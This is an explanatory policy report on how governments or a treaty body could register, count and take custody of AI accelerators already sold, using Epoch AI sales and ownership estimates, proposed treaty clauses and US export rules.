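# Registering, Counting and Taking Custody of AI Chips Already in Use

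## What is proposed, and why chips already sold matter

Under proposals for chip registration and custody, governments, or an international body acting for them, would record who holds the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, and where. They would then compare this record with what manufacturers shipped. In the strictest versions, they would also keep every large holding in a facility open to inspectors. Researchers began to work out the idea in detail in 2023. Some want to use it to enforce American export controls, others to let rival states check each other's AI development, and a few to stop the development of more capable AI. Owners already run millions of these chips, so any such scheme would start with a large stock sold before it existed.

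### The chips and how to measure them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Examples include Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring AI training, distinguishes these chips from gaming cards by how fast chips can pass data to one another.

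That speed matters because no single chip can train a large model quickly enough to be useful. Training means adjusting billions of internal numbers, step by step, until the model's output improves. Developers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic calculation. The largest runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and the chips must exchange results throughout.

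Chips differ greatly in speed, so a rule that only counted them would treat an old, slow chip like a new, fast one. The H100-equivalent avoids this by expressing a chip's speed as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the unit at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The unit ignores memory, which also affects training, but Scher and colleagues judge that raw speed matters more.

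The proposal's calculations show why the number of chips matters. Sixteen H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have taken those chips six years. They would need two centuries to reach 10^26 FLOP, a level that several governments have used as a trigger for extra scrutiny. A developer who wanted to reach it in a hundred days would need about 12,000 H100s.

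A register is a standing record of which chips exist, who holds them and where they are. An inventory is a physical count at one moment. It supplies the register's first entries but starts to go out of date with the next sale. Custody means keeping chips in a declared place under controls, such as seals and cameras, that would reveal their removal or replacement. It does not require a change of ownership. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, the system under which states declare their uranium and plutonium and international inspectors check their records.

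### How the proposals developed

In Shavit's design, inspectors draw a random sample of a company's chips and read logs of past training from them. The sample would be unreliable if the company could keep half its chips off the list, so Shavit proposed a "chip-owner directory". Each chip would pass through a chain of custody from the factory onward, with the most recent holder answerable for any loss, until its identification number was entered in the directory beside the final owner's name. Counting new chips looked manageable because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips of the necessary class in 2023. But Shavit conceded that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features and "may not be retrofittable nor even locatable by governments", and expected them to matter less as newer chips outpaced them.

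*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a scheme modeled on nuclear inspections. States would report to an international organization the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory, along with the machines that make the chips. Data-center-grade chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, stores and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Baker offered the scheme to show that methods with nuclear precedents could verify an AI treaty, and explicitly did not propose it as policy. Nuclear safeguards that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and a chip register could have the same weakness.

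US export policy gave the idea a more immediate use. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, examined a register that would be kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Manufacturers would register high-end chips, and later holders would report transfers. Registration by manufacturers looked easy to enforce, since Nvidia and AMD held more than 95 percent of the market. Requiring later holders to report transfers would mean expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to certain goods made abroad, to cover sales between two foreign companies. In another variant, an international non-profit would keep the register, and buyer and seller would both confirm each sale.

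*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed making export controls part of a wider regime. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that met agreed safety standards could import large quantities of the best chips. The agreement would start with a registry, using data from as few as six companies, and later add a documented chain of custody and random audits.

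Two 2025 proposals treat chips already sold differently. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, centers on production and would have factories and suppliers report output and sales to an international body. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie propose that future AI chips carry a second, tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had been doing. For chips without one, they propose a "census" based on manufacturers' records and any existing government registries, followed by oversight and, for some fraction of the chips, recall and retrofitting.

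Scher and colleagues make the most far-reaching proposal, a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22 FLOP. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within months of the treaty's start. Owners would keep title and could still use the chips for permitted work, remotely if necessary. Smaller sets could stay where they were, provided nobody combined them.

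| Proposal | Which chips | Who keeps the record | Existing stock | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Specialized data-center AI chips | A consortium of governments | Only in part; many older chips may be impossible to locate | No; owners accept sample inspections |
| Baker | Cutting-edge AI chips on a state's territory | An international organization | Yes, in principle | Partial; only certain kinds of site may hold them |
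| Cheng | High-end AI chips | BIS | Duties center on manufacture and transfer | No |
| Belfield | State-of-the-art AI chips | The US and its allies | Yes, in principle; company reports cover stock and flow | A paper trail with audits |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | High-performance AI chips | An international body | Centers on new production and sales | No |
| Aarne and Petrie | AI-relevant chips, with or without built-in controls | An international body | Yes, by census | No; inspections and some recalls |
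| Scher and colleagues | Any set above 16 H100-equivalents | The coalition's technical body | Yes | Yes, in monitored facilities |

Registers have broader support than custody. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, which overlap only partly with those in the table above. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only the treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to consolidate chips in monitored facilities.

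### Export control and a halt need different registers

An export-control register is meant to keep chips from reaching particular users. The Chip Security Act, which was moving through the US Congress in April 2026, would make companies verify that AI chips remain in authorized locations. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the Act's purpose is to stop diversion to foreign adversaries, chiefly China. An agency with that purpose needs to know about transfers, because even a single crate on its way to a front company is a greater concern than 100,000 chips held by an American cloud company.

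Under a halt, any large holding of chips could be a violation, including the American company's. Inspectors would need to know how many chips there are in total and that none have moved since they were counted, so Scher and colleagues propose taking custody of them. Shavit and Baker do not specify a rule, and ask only how one government could convince another that a rule on training was being followed.

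The purpose also determines how much old chips matter. A halt is supposed to stop the frontier, and a cluster that can carry out a forbidden run this year can carry out the same run in three years, however far it lags behind newer chips. Old chips matter less when the aim is to keep a rival behind a moving frontier. Belfield's argument is a good one in that case: state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because they are out of date within a few years, or even months, and a company cut off from new ones can no longer compete.

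### The dispute over old stock

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that it would be better to begin with production, because existing chips seem difficult to find and newly made ones will soon far outnumber them. The premise about growth is sound. In March 2023 Shavit wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of AI chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a later count of 20.2 million by the research group Epoch AI. The two figures may not cover the same chips, but they imply that the number grew at least twentyfold in about three years, nearly tripling each year. If that pace held, the chips in use today would make up a third of the world's total after one year, a ninth after two, and less than 4 percent after three.

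Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Suppose a census missed 1 percent of 20.2 million chips, or about 200,000, each as powerful as an H100. Networked together at the efficiency assumed earlier, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half and 10^26 in about six days. A thousand of them would reach 10^24 in twelve days. Making more new chips would not change these times.

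It would be hard to hide 200,000 chips in one building, so the realistic worry is smaller, scattered holdings. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes how an evader could add older, unregistered hardware to tracked chips to push a training run over a legal threshold without the regulator's knowledge. Spreading a run across sites wastes computing power, so it takes more chips. For this reason, the same paper finds that a register covering a large fraction of existing chips would be hard to evade.

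Scher and colleagues note that chips typically stay in service for only a few years, which supports Shavit's expectation that old chips will matter less over time. But they also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. Unless research slows, a hidden chip that still works can do more harm each year.

Rapid growth can strengthen the case for covering chips already in use, because the existing stock includes everything owners have installed by the day the regime begins. Scher and colleagues expect chips with built-in controls that could withstand a capable state to take another two to five years to develop. If the stock triples each year, waiting two years would leave nine times as many chips to find as there are now. Their treaty would also let the coalition cap annual chip production at replacement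 plus modest expansion, and under such a cap new chips would never far outnumber the old ones.

Their second answer is that if owners could choose whether to submit their chips, some would refuse, and Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips. Growth does not affect this problem. Compulsory submission would not remove the suspicion either, because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, a government may be able to get companies under its jurisdiction to falsify their records. Only checks that a rival can carry out itself would help. Aarne and Petrie still expect a census to reach very high coverage without much trouble, since a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of the chips. They think it could reduce the uncounted chips to a level comparable with other marginal sources of computing power, such as consumer chips. Whether that is low enough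 depends on how much computing power a violation takes. A halt at 10^24 FLOP leaves room for far fewer uncounted chips than a rule aimed only at the most powerful models.

The third answer is practical. With current technology, inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing unless they can get to it, and owners can decline to install new software checks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore give priority to finding the chips at one point in time and then keeping them under watch. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because several modest sites may be able to train a model together. Growth in the number of chips weakens this argument only once most chips can prove their location and activity, and even then the argument still applies to older chips.

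Together, the answers strongly support covering old chips under a halt. The case for covering them under export control is weaker, and a register that began with new production would still be useful there.

### The objection from state power

A government that knows where every large set of AI chips is, and can send inspectors there, has a new kind of power. Taking custody of the chips increases that power, because chips gathered in a few places are easier to switch off. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, but they admit that a state could abuse their plan's centralized infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends.

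They reply that without a halt, a private company will probably build superintelligence under minimal public oversight, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. A halt, they argue, would prevent that concentration of power and allow time to build better institutions. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports and inspects nuclear facilities, and that joint control by several states, narrow legal authority and transparency could limit abuse.

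The comparison will persuade readers who think superintelligence is near, but those who think it is distant will compare the regime with ordinary political life and see it as a large addition to state power. The proposed safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the treaty's structure, because its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

Shavit's more modest defense is that the design leaves personal computers alone and, because it cannot detect small training runs, is less useful to an authoritarian government. Shavit calls the framework non-coercive because it depends on the inspected party's continuing consent. That is true between states, but a company or university whose own government orders it to register cannot refuse. Cheng adds that if Washington demanded reports of chip sales worldwide, allies would probably object to the reach of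 American surveillance.

The regime would extend further into private life if its threshold had to fall. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop below one within three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues regard monitoring consumer computers as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. To avoid it, they propose restricting AI research, so their version of the regime would also limit what people may study.

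## Counting the chips that exist and finding out who holds them

A regulator could estimate how many AI chips exist before any owner declares one. Most of the big chip designers are listed companies that publish their revenue, and revenue divided by price gives a rough number of chips. The most detailed public estimate is *AI Chip Sales*, an open database that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese firms, Huawei and Cambricon.

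### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data starts its Nvidia estimate with the "Compute" line in the company's quarterly accounts, which leaves out gaming cards and most networking equipment. This line came to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. The researchers subtract a few percent for software and cloud services, split the rest among chip models using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and divide each model's revenue by its average price.

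One example is the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. It brought in about 13 percent of Compute revenue that year, or some $13 billion. At the average price of $12,200 that Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia sold slightly more than a million of them. Analysts cited by Reuters had also estimated about a million, but Epoch AI relied partly on the same report to set its price, so the two estimates are not independent. The last step is to convert the count into H100-equivalents. An H20 can perform about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 about 1,980 trillion, so a million H20s equal only about 150,000 H100s in computing power.

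Chips from other makers have to be counted differently. Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, whose accounts combine them with other customers' chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on them in 2025. To get a price per chip, Epoch adds up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging, then applies a profit margin of about 60 percent for Broadcom. It estimates that the seventh-generation TPU costs about $5,000 to make and sells to Google for about $12,000. The main evidence for Amazon's Trainium chips is a figure from Amazon itself.

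Huawei's chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, and its best estimate for 2025 is about 800,000 Ascend chips. The US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely inside China. Negotiators of a treaty between Washington and Beijing would therefore have to start with estimates for China's largest chip designer that differ by a factor of four.

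The conversion also depends on the numerical precision at which speed is measured. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit speed. For most chips the two give the same ratio, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. If the published specifications are right, Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is an exception, counting as 0.26 of an H100 at 8 bits and about 0.35 at 16. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, its owner could keep 61 chips outside the regime by the 8-bit measure and 45 by the 16-bit measure. Neither measure accounts for memory or the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* index has added an estimate that does, and by that estimate the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw speed.

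### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to express the uncertainty in its estimates. A program draws each unknown (a price, a margin, a chip model's share of sales) at random from a plausible range, repeats this thousands of times and records the spread of results. Most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's data extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

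Companies have since released figures that can be used to check the method. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell estimate was 15 percent too low, but the Hopper estimate was too high, so the combined total is within 3 percent of Nvidia's. The researchers took Huang's figures into account when they set their Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025, which weakens this agreement as evidence for the method.

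Amazon provided a fairer test, and the estimate was less accurate. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million. Epoch's researchers had started from two large data centers, which they studied partly through satellite images, and then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. Revenue is probably a better guide than extrapolation from the sites outsiders can see.

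### The newest totals

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database opened in January 2026. The figure for the end of 2025 is now about 20 million, and makers sold more than half of that in 2025.

Early reports, such as *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), put the growth of AI computing power at 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That figure describes sales, since the trend comes from the computing power sold in each quarter, as Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. It also includes an exceptional year, 2023. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly sales had grown about sixfold that year, after the release of ChatGPT, and about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

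Published figures for 2026 are partial, but a rough projection is possible. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5 percent of the total, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, which uses Epoch AI's data. That implies about 4.5 million for all makers. If sales then kept growing at 2.5 times a year, makers added some 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, and the stock passed 40 million by the end of September. Google's chips are consistent with that growth rate. They accounted for 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. A census that began today would probably have to cover about twice the stock that existed a year ago.

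Koopmanschap and Barten cite a total of 20.2 million chips at the end of 2025. They write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to others.

These are H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total must be in the same unit. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a similar New York Times figure for China, 1.16 million, which is explicitly in H100-equivalents.

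A register needs an entry for every physical chip, so anyone planning one needs chip counts as well as H100-equivalents. Huawei's output for 2024 and 2025 comes to about 1.25 million chips but only 710,000 H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which amount to 2 million H100-equivalents. The 20.2 million figure is in H100-equivalents, while Shavit's "hundreds of thousands" in 2023 refers to chips, so comparing the two is a poor guide to how fast the number of chips to register has grown.

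### Who owns them

How the stock is divided among owners also has to be inferred. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data starts from Nvidia's statements that its biggest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Financial analysts' estimates of each company's share for 2024 average 21 percent for Microsoft, 11 for Meta and 8 each for Amazon and Google. Epoch AI compares these estimates with the companies' spending on buildings and equipment, and on that basis raised Meta's share to about 13 percent for 2025. It also adds 3 to 6 percent to the large buyers' chip counts because they pay less per chip.

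Researchers can estimate some owners' chip holdings from physical evidence such as power capacity. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Judging by its filings, it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. In 2025 CoreWeave published only its megawatts, so Epoch AI used them to estimate the number of chips. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that those chips should have earned $4.93 billion in rent, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Including chips still waiting for electricity, CoreWeave held about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 in two data centers around Memphis.

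Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That share of the total stock of 20.2 million is 14.3 million. Adding CoreWeave and xAI gives 15.7 million, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe as traced. Declarations from these seven companies would therefore have covered 78 percent of the stock. The top five's share may not keep rising, since Nvidia reported that other customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026.

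Epoch AI assigned most of the chips by share of revenue rather than by tracking them, a method that yields no serial numbers or addresses. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's separate survey of large data centers had located only 15 percent of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the holders of the 3.36 million in the "other" category as smaller neoclouds, projects backed by governments outside the United States, companies that want to keep their data in-house, and scientific laboratories. The figure is the total minus the named holdings, so a small percentage error in the total can produce a large one in this figure. If the total were wrong by up to 10 percent and the named holdings were right, "other" could be anywhere from 1.3 million to 5.4 million.

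The Chinese figure combines all mainland companies and leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Customs records show which countries chips went to, not which companies own them. Using these records, Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. China's share by location is therefore nearly twice its share by ownership. The periods and methods differ, but smuggling could explain much of the gap.

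### Large sites and small ones

The largest sites are growing quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled data on about 500 machines, found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months, as builders used more and better chips. More recent data from Epoch AI show the record for a single data center doubling every seven months, from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. Oracle's campus at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, had about 510,000 by March 2026.

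Training works best when the chips are close together, and a developer that has secured land and hundreds of megawatts of electricity has a strong reason to fill the site. But a hospital or university that wants to run its own models may need only a server or two, and there are far more buyers of that kind. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. Both counts include data centers with no AI chips, so they are only a rough guide to how many small AI sites there are for each large one. For every data center above 10 megawatts, there are at least seven, and perhaps ninety, above 0.1 megawatts.

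The evidence suggests that a handful of companies hold most of the chips, but not that a handful of sites do. Amazon's two largest Trainium sites, xAI's two in Memphis and Oracle's at Abilene together held about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, or 7 percent of the world total. Most of the rest must be spread over hundreds of data centers.

No public list gives the size of every site, so the example below uses invented numbers. They add up to the 20.2 million total, and the first row roughly matches the share that Epoch AI has located.

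| Type of site | Number of sites | Average H100-equivalents | Total | Share covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest campuses | 10 | 300,000 | 3.0 million | 15% |
| Large data centers | 300 | 40,000 | 12.0 million | 74% |
| Mid-sized clusters | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4.0 million | 94% |
| Small clusters | 12,000 | 100 | 1.2 million | 100% |

Registering the top 310 sites, about 2 percent of the total, would cover 74 percent of the computing power. Covering the next 20 percent would take 2,000 more registrations, and covering the final 6 percent would take another 12,000.

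Whether 74 percent is enough depends on the rule being enforced. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a cluster of 2,000 H100s needs more than a year and a half to perform 10^26 FLOP, so a regulator concerned only with runs of that size could probably ignore mid-sized clusters for a time, provided their owners did not link them together. But the main rule of the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which the same cluster reaches in six days. A register of the top 310 sites would leave 2,000 unregistered sites where someone could break that rule within a week. Even a cluster of 100 H100s could break it in four months.

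### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other makers. The count is too low for older chips as a result, and it omits the first year and a half of shipments of Nvidia's A100, which began in June 2020. Epoch AI also does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped, which makes the count too high, since a typical chip probably lasts three to six years. Neither error changes the total much, because recent sales are so large, but both matter to an inspector who has to account for individual chips.

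The data also omit several makers, including Intel, Microsoft, the start-up Cerebras and Meta, which said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips. Epoch AI thinks the missing makers together account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. That margin is reasonable in a study of the industry, but a census based on these data could leave out nearly 2 million H100-equivalents.

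The data exclude gaming cards, on the grounds that they are a small part of Nvidia's business and less suited to large AI workloads. The data also exclude unsold stock. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30 percent of a recent quarter's sales. Makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so a chip counted as sold may still be weeks or months away from the data center that will use it.

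The owner of a chip is often not the one using it. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Colossus 1, one of the Memphis sites, belongs to SpaceX's AI business, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Oracle leases data centers, so a third company may run the building. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were using about 2.9 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. If a regulator had asked the two companies to list the chips they owned, they would have listed almost none.

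## Building the register: who declares what, and when

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts the duty to declare on governments, to deal with the gap between owning chips and using them. Under Article V, each member state must give the coalition's technical body a register of every covered cluster in its jurisdiction. The register must state where the chips are, their type and quantity, how they are connected and, "where available", their serial numbers or other unique identifiers. Governments must first file the register within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days.

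Transfer notices keep the register current between updates. A government must announce any planned move of AI chips, at home or abroad, at least 14 days ahead, and the chips may not leave until the technical body approves. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the holder may move the chips first, and the government must report the move as soon as practicable. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, so an owner cannot write off a chip and keep it.

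The register has a field for connections because the treaty's definition of a cluster depends partly on them. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are a covered cluster, and so is a single Nvidia GB200 rack, which holds 72 chips. Two of the H100 servers come to exactly 16 H100-equivalents, which is not enough to be covered. If an owner had two such pairs in different towns, renting a line faster than 25 gigabits per second between them would be enough to make all four servers declarable.

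Governments must locate, list and consolidate their clusters by the same deadline, day 120, so the first register may record chips only at their final locations. A chip that disappeared during a move might never have been listed. Transfer notices close part of this gap, but if 7,000 small clusters had to move in 120 days, the technical body would have to approve nearly 60 moves a day. A provisional list, due perhaps 30 days in and before any chips move, would help catch such losses with little extra work.

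Ninety days is also a long interval while production continues. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, makers ship enough chips each quarter to add about 25% to the computing power of the existing stock. Without factory reports, the register would be badly out of date before its first update.

### Who fills in the form

Each government still has to decide which company reports a given chip. The owner has purchase records, but it may be a leasing firm or a shell company set up by lenders, with staff who have never seen the servers. The operator, which runs the machines, can read their serial numbers and knows when one fails. The landlord knows who rents its space and uses its electricity, but usually cannot open a tenant's locked cage.

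Landlords matter because the treaty counts chips by place. Three tenants in the same building, each with a single server of eight H100s, could together form a covered cluster that only the landlord is likely to notice.

The most workable arrangement is probably for the operator to file, the owner to confirm the entry, and the landlord to report which tenants have AI hardware and how much power they draw. A false entry would then usually need two companies to agree on it. Only one company should file for any given chip, because if Oracle and OpenAI both declared the chips at Abilene, the register would count them twice.

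Leased and financed chips can go in the same register as other chips, with extra fields. The entry should name the owner's ultimate parent and any lender with a claim on the chips, since a lender may seize and sell them if the borrower defaults. Rental customers can change by the hour, so it makes sense to name only those that use a large share of a cluster for weeks or months.

The treaty combines national registers with an international one, much as states report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Companies then answer to a government that can license and prosecute them, which an international body cannot do. But a government could edit the declarations before passing them on. Operators could guard against this by sending the international body a sealed copy on the day they file with their government.

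Article V contains no exemption for military or intelligence clusters. A government that runs a secret cluster is unlikely to reveal the cluster's location to a body in which its main rival has a veto. It might agree to declare the type and number of chips and put the location in a sealed annex, which inspectors could open only under agreed conditions. Such an annex would be an obvious place to hide chips, so negotiators would have to cap the number of chips it could cover.

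### What identifies a chip

A register could list sites, servers or individual chips. A list of sites is short and shows inspectors where to go, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had replaced a hundred new chips with old ones. A list of servers fits the way data centers buy and install equipment, but it would miss repairs, because the server's own number stays the same when a technician replaces a failed chip. The treaty calls for identifiers of all the chips in a cluster, and the practical way to record them is to list chips under servers and servers under sites.

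The register also needs to define "chip." Nvidia's Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, and the company has at times counted each piece as a GPU. Without a definition, one honest operator could report a server as having eight chips and another could report the same server as having sixteen. Counting packages is simpler, since technicians handle and replace whole packages.

| Identifier | Where it is | After a repair | After relabeling |
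|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | A label on the card or module | Changes when a technician replaces the module | Lost or forged |
| Server serial number | The chassis, and usually the server's management software | Stays the same even if every chip inside is new | A forger can replace the label and may be able to rewrite the software copy |
| Stored serial number | Memory on the card or module | Stays with the board if someone moves the processor to another | Survives a new label, but someone with the right tools may overwrite it |
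| Internal key | Inside the processor | Survives as long as the processor works | Unaffected |

The internal key is the best identifier. Nvidia puts a secret key into each H100 at the factory, and the chip can use it to prove its identity without revealing the key. Nvidia's data-center GPUs from before the H100's generation lack this feature, so the many A100s still in service must be identified by serial number. The printed label is also still useful for identifying dead chips, which can't use their keys.

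Operators should record every identifier a chip has and log each repair, including the numbers of the old and new parts. If a registered key later turned up on an unfamiliar board, the log would show whether a technician had swapped the board or someone had tried to disguise the chip.

### A sample entry

The entry below is for an invented cluster of 512 H100s under a treaty that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Article V requires the first five fields, and the others are the additions suggested above.

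| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Building 4, Example Business Park, Rotterdam; hall 2, racks 1–16 |
| Type | Nvidia H100 SXM, 80 gigabytes of memory |
| Quantity | 512 chips in 64 servers; 509 working, 3 failed and awaiting certified destruction |
| Identifiers | 64 server numbers; for each chip, its printed and stored serial numbers and the public half of its internal key (512 lines attached) |
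| Interconnects | 400 gigabits per second per chip between servers; one 10-gigabit line out of the building |
| Computing power | 512 H100-equivalents |
| Operator (files the entry) | Cloud company A |
| Owner (confirms the entry) | Leasing company B, a subsidiary of bank C |
| Lender with a claim | None |
| Landlord | Data-center company D |
| Main user | Hospital group E: 256 chips until December 2027 |
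| Repairs since purchase | 11 modules replaced; log attached |
| Filing date | May 1, 2027; next update due by July 30 |
| Planned transfers | 8 servers (64 chips) to Antwerp on June 21; notice given June 4 |

The three dead chips still count toward the total. The 64 chips bound for Antwerp will be a covered cluster on their own, so they need an entry there as soon as they arrive. Because these chips will cross a border, the Dutch and Belgian governments must both agree on the route, custody and receipt with the technical body.

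### Reporting duties that already exist

Governments have asked for parts of this information before, usually from far fewer holders. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on the existence, location and computing power of very large computing clusters from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one. The provisional threshold was 10^20 operations per second, which takes between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on numerical precision. Only the largest data centers of the time came near that size, so hardly anyone would have had to file. BIS proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal became a final rule.

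The closest existing model for a register entry is the BIS program for "validated end user" data centers. BIS vets a foreign data center once and lets it receive chips without a license for each shipment. In return, the operator keeps an inventory log and reports twice a year. Only operators that want American chips on these terms apply, so BIS cannot use the program to learn how many chips anyone else has. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a January 2025 plan to use such programs to govern chip exports to most countries. BIS never enforced that rule.

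Companies that make or ship chips have other duties. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025), a BIS rule, requires chip factories to vet new customers and expands reporting on transactions with parties who might divert chips. A January 2026 rule on exports to China, also in the Federal Register, requires license applicants to list remote users who are based in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are. An outside laboratory must also confirm the capabilities of the chips in every shipment before it leaves the United States. That check would give a register a reliable entry for chip type, at least for those shipments.

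### The BIS rule of November 2026

The newest American duties come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. They close a gap that BIS itself had left open. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the agency took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could legally rent one in a third country. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to end that kind of workaround.

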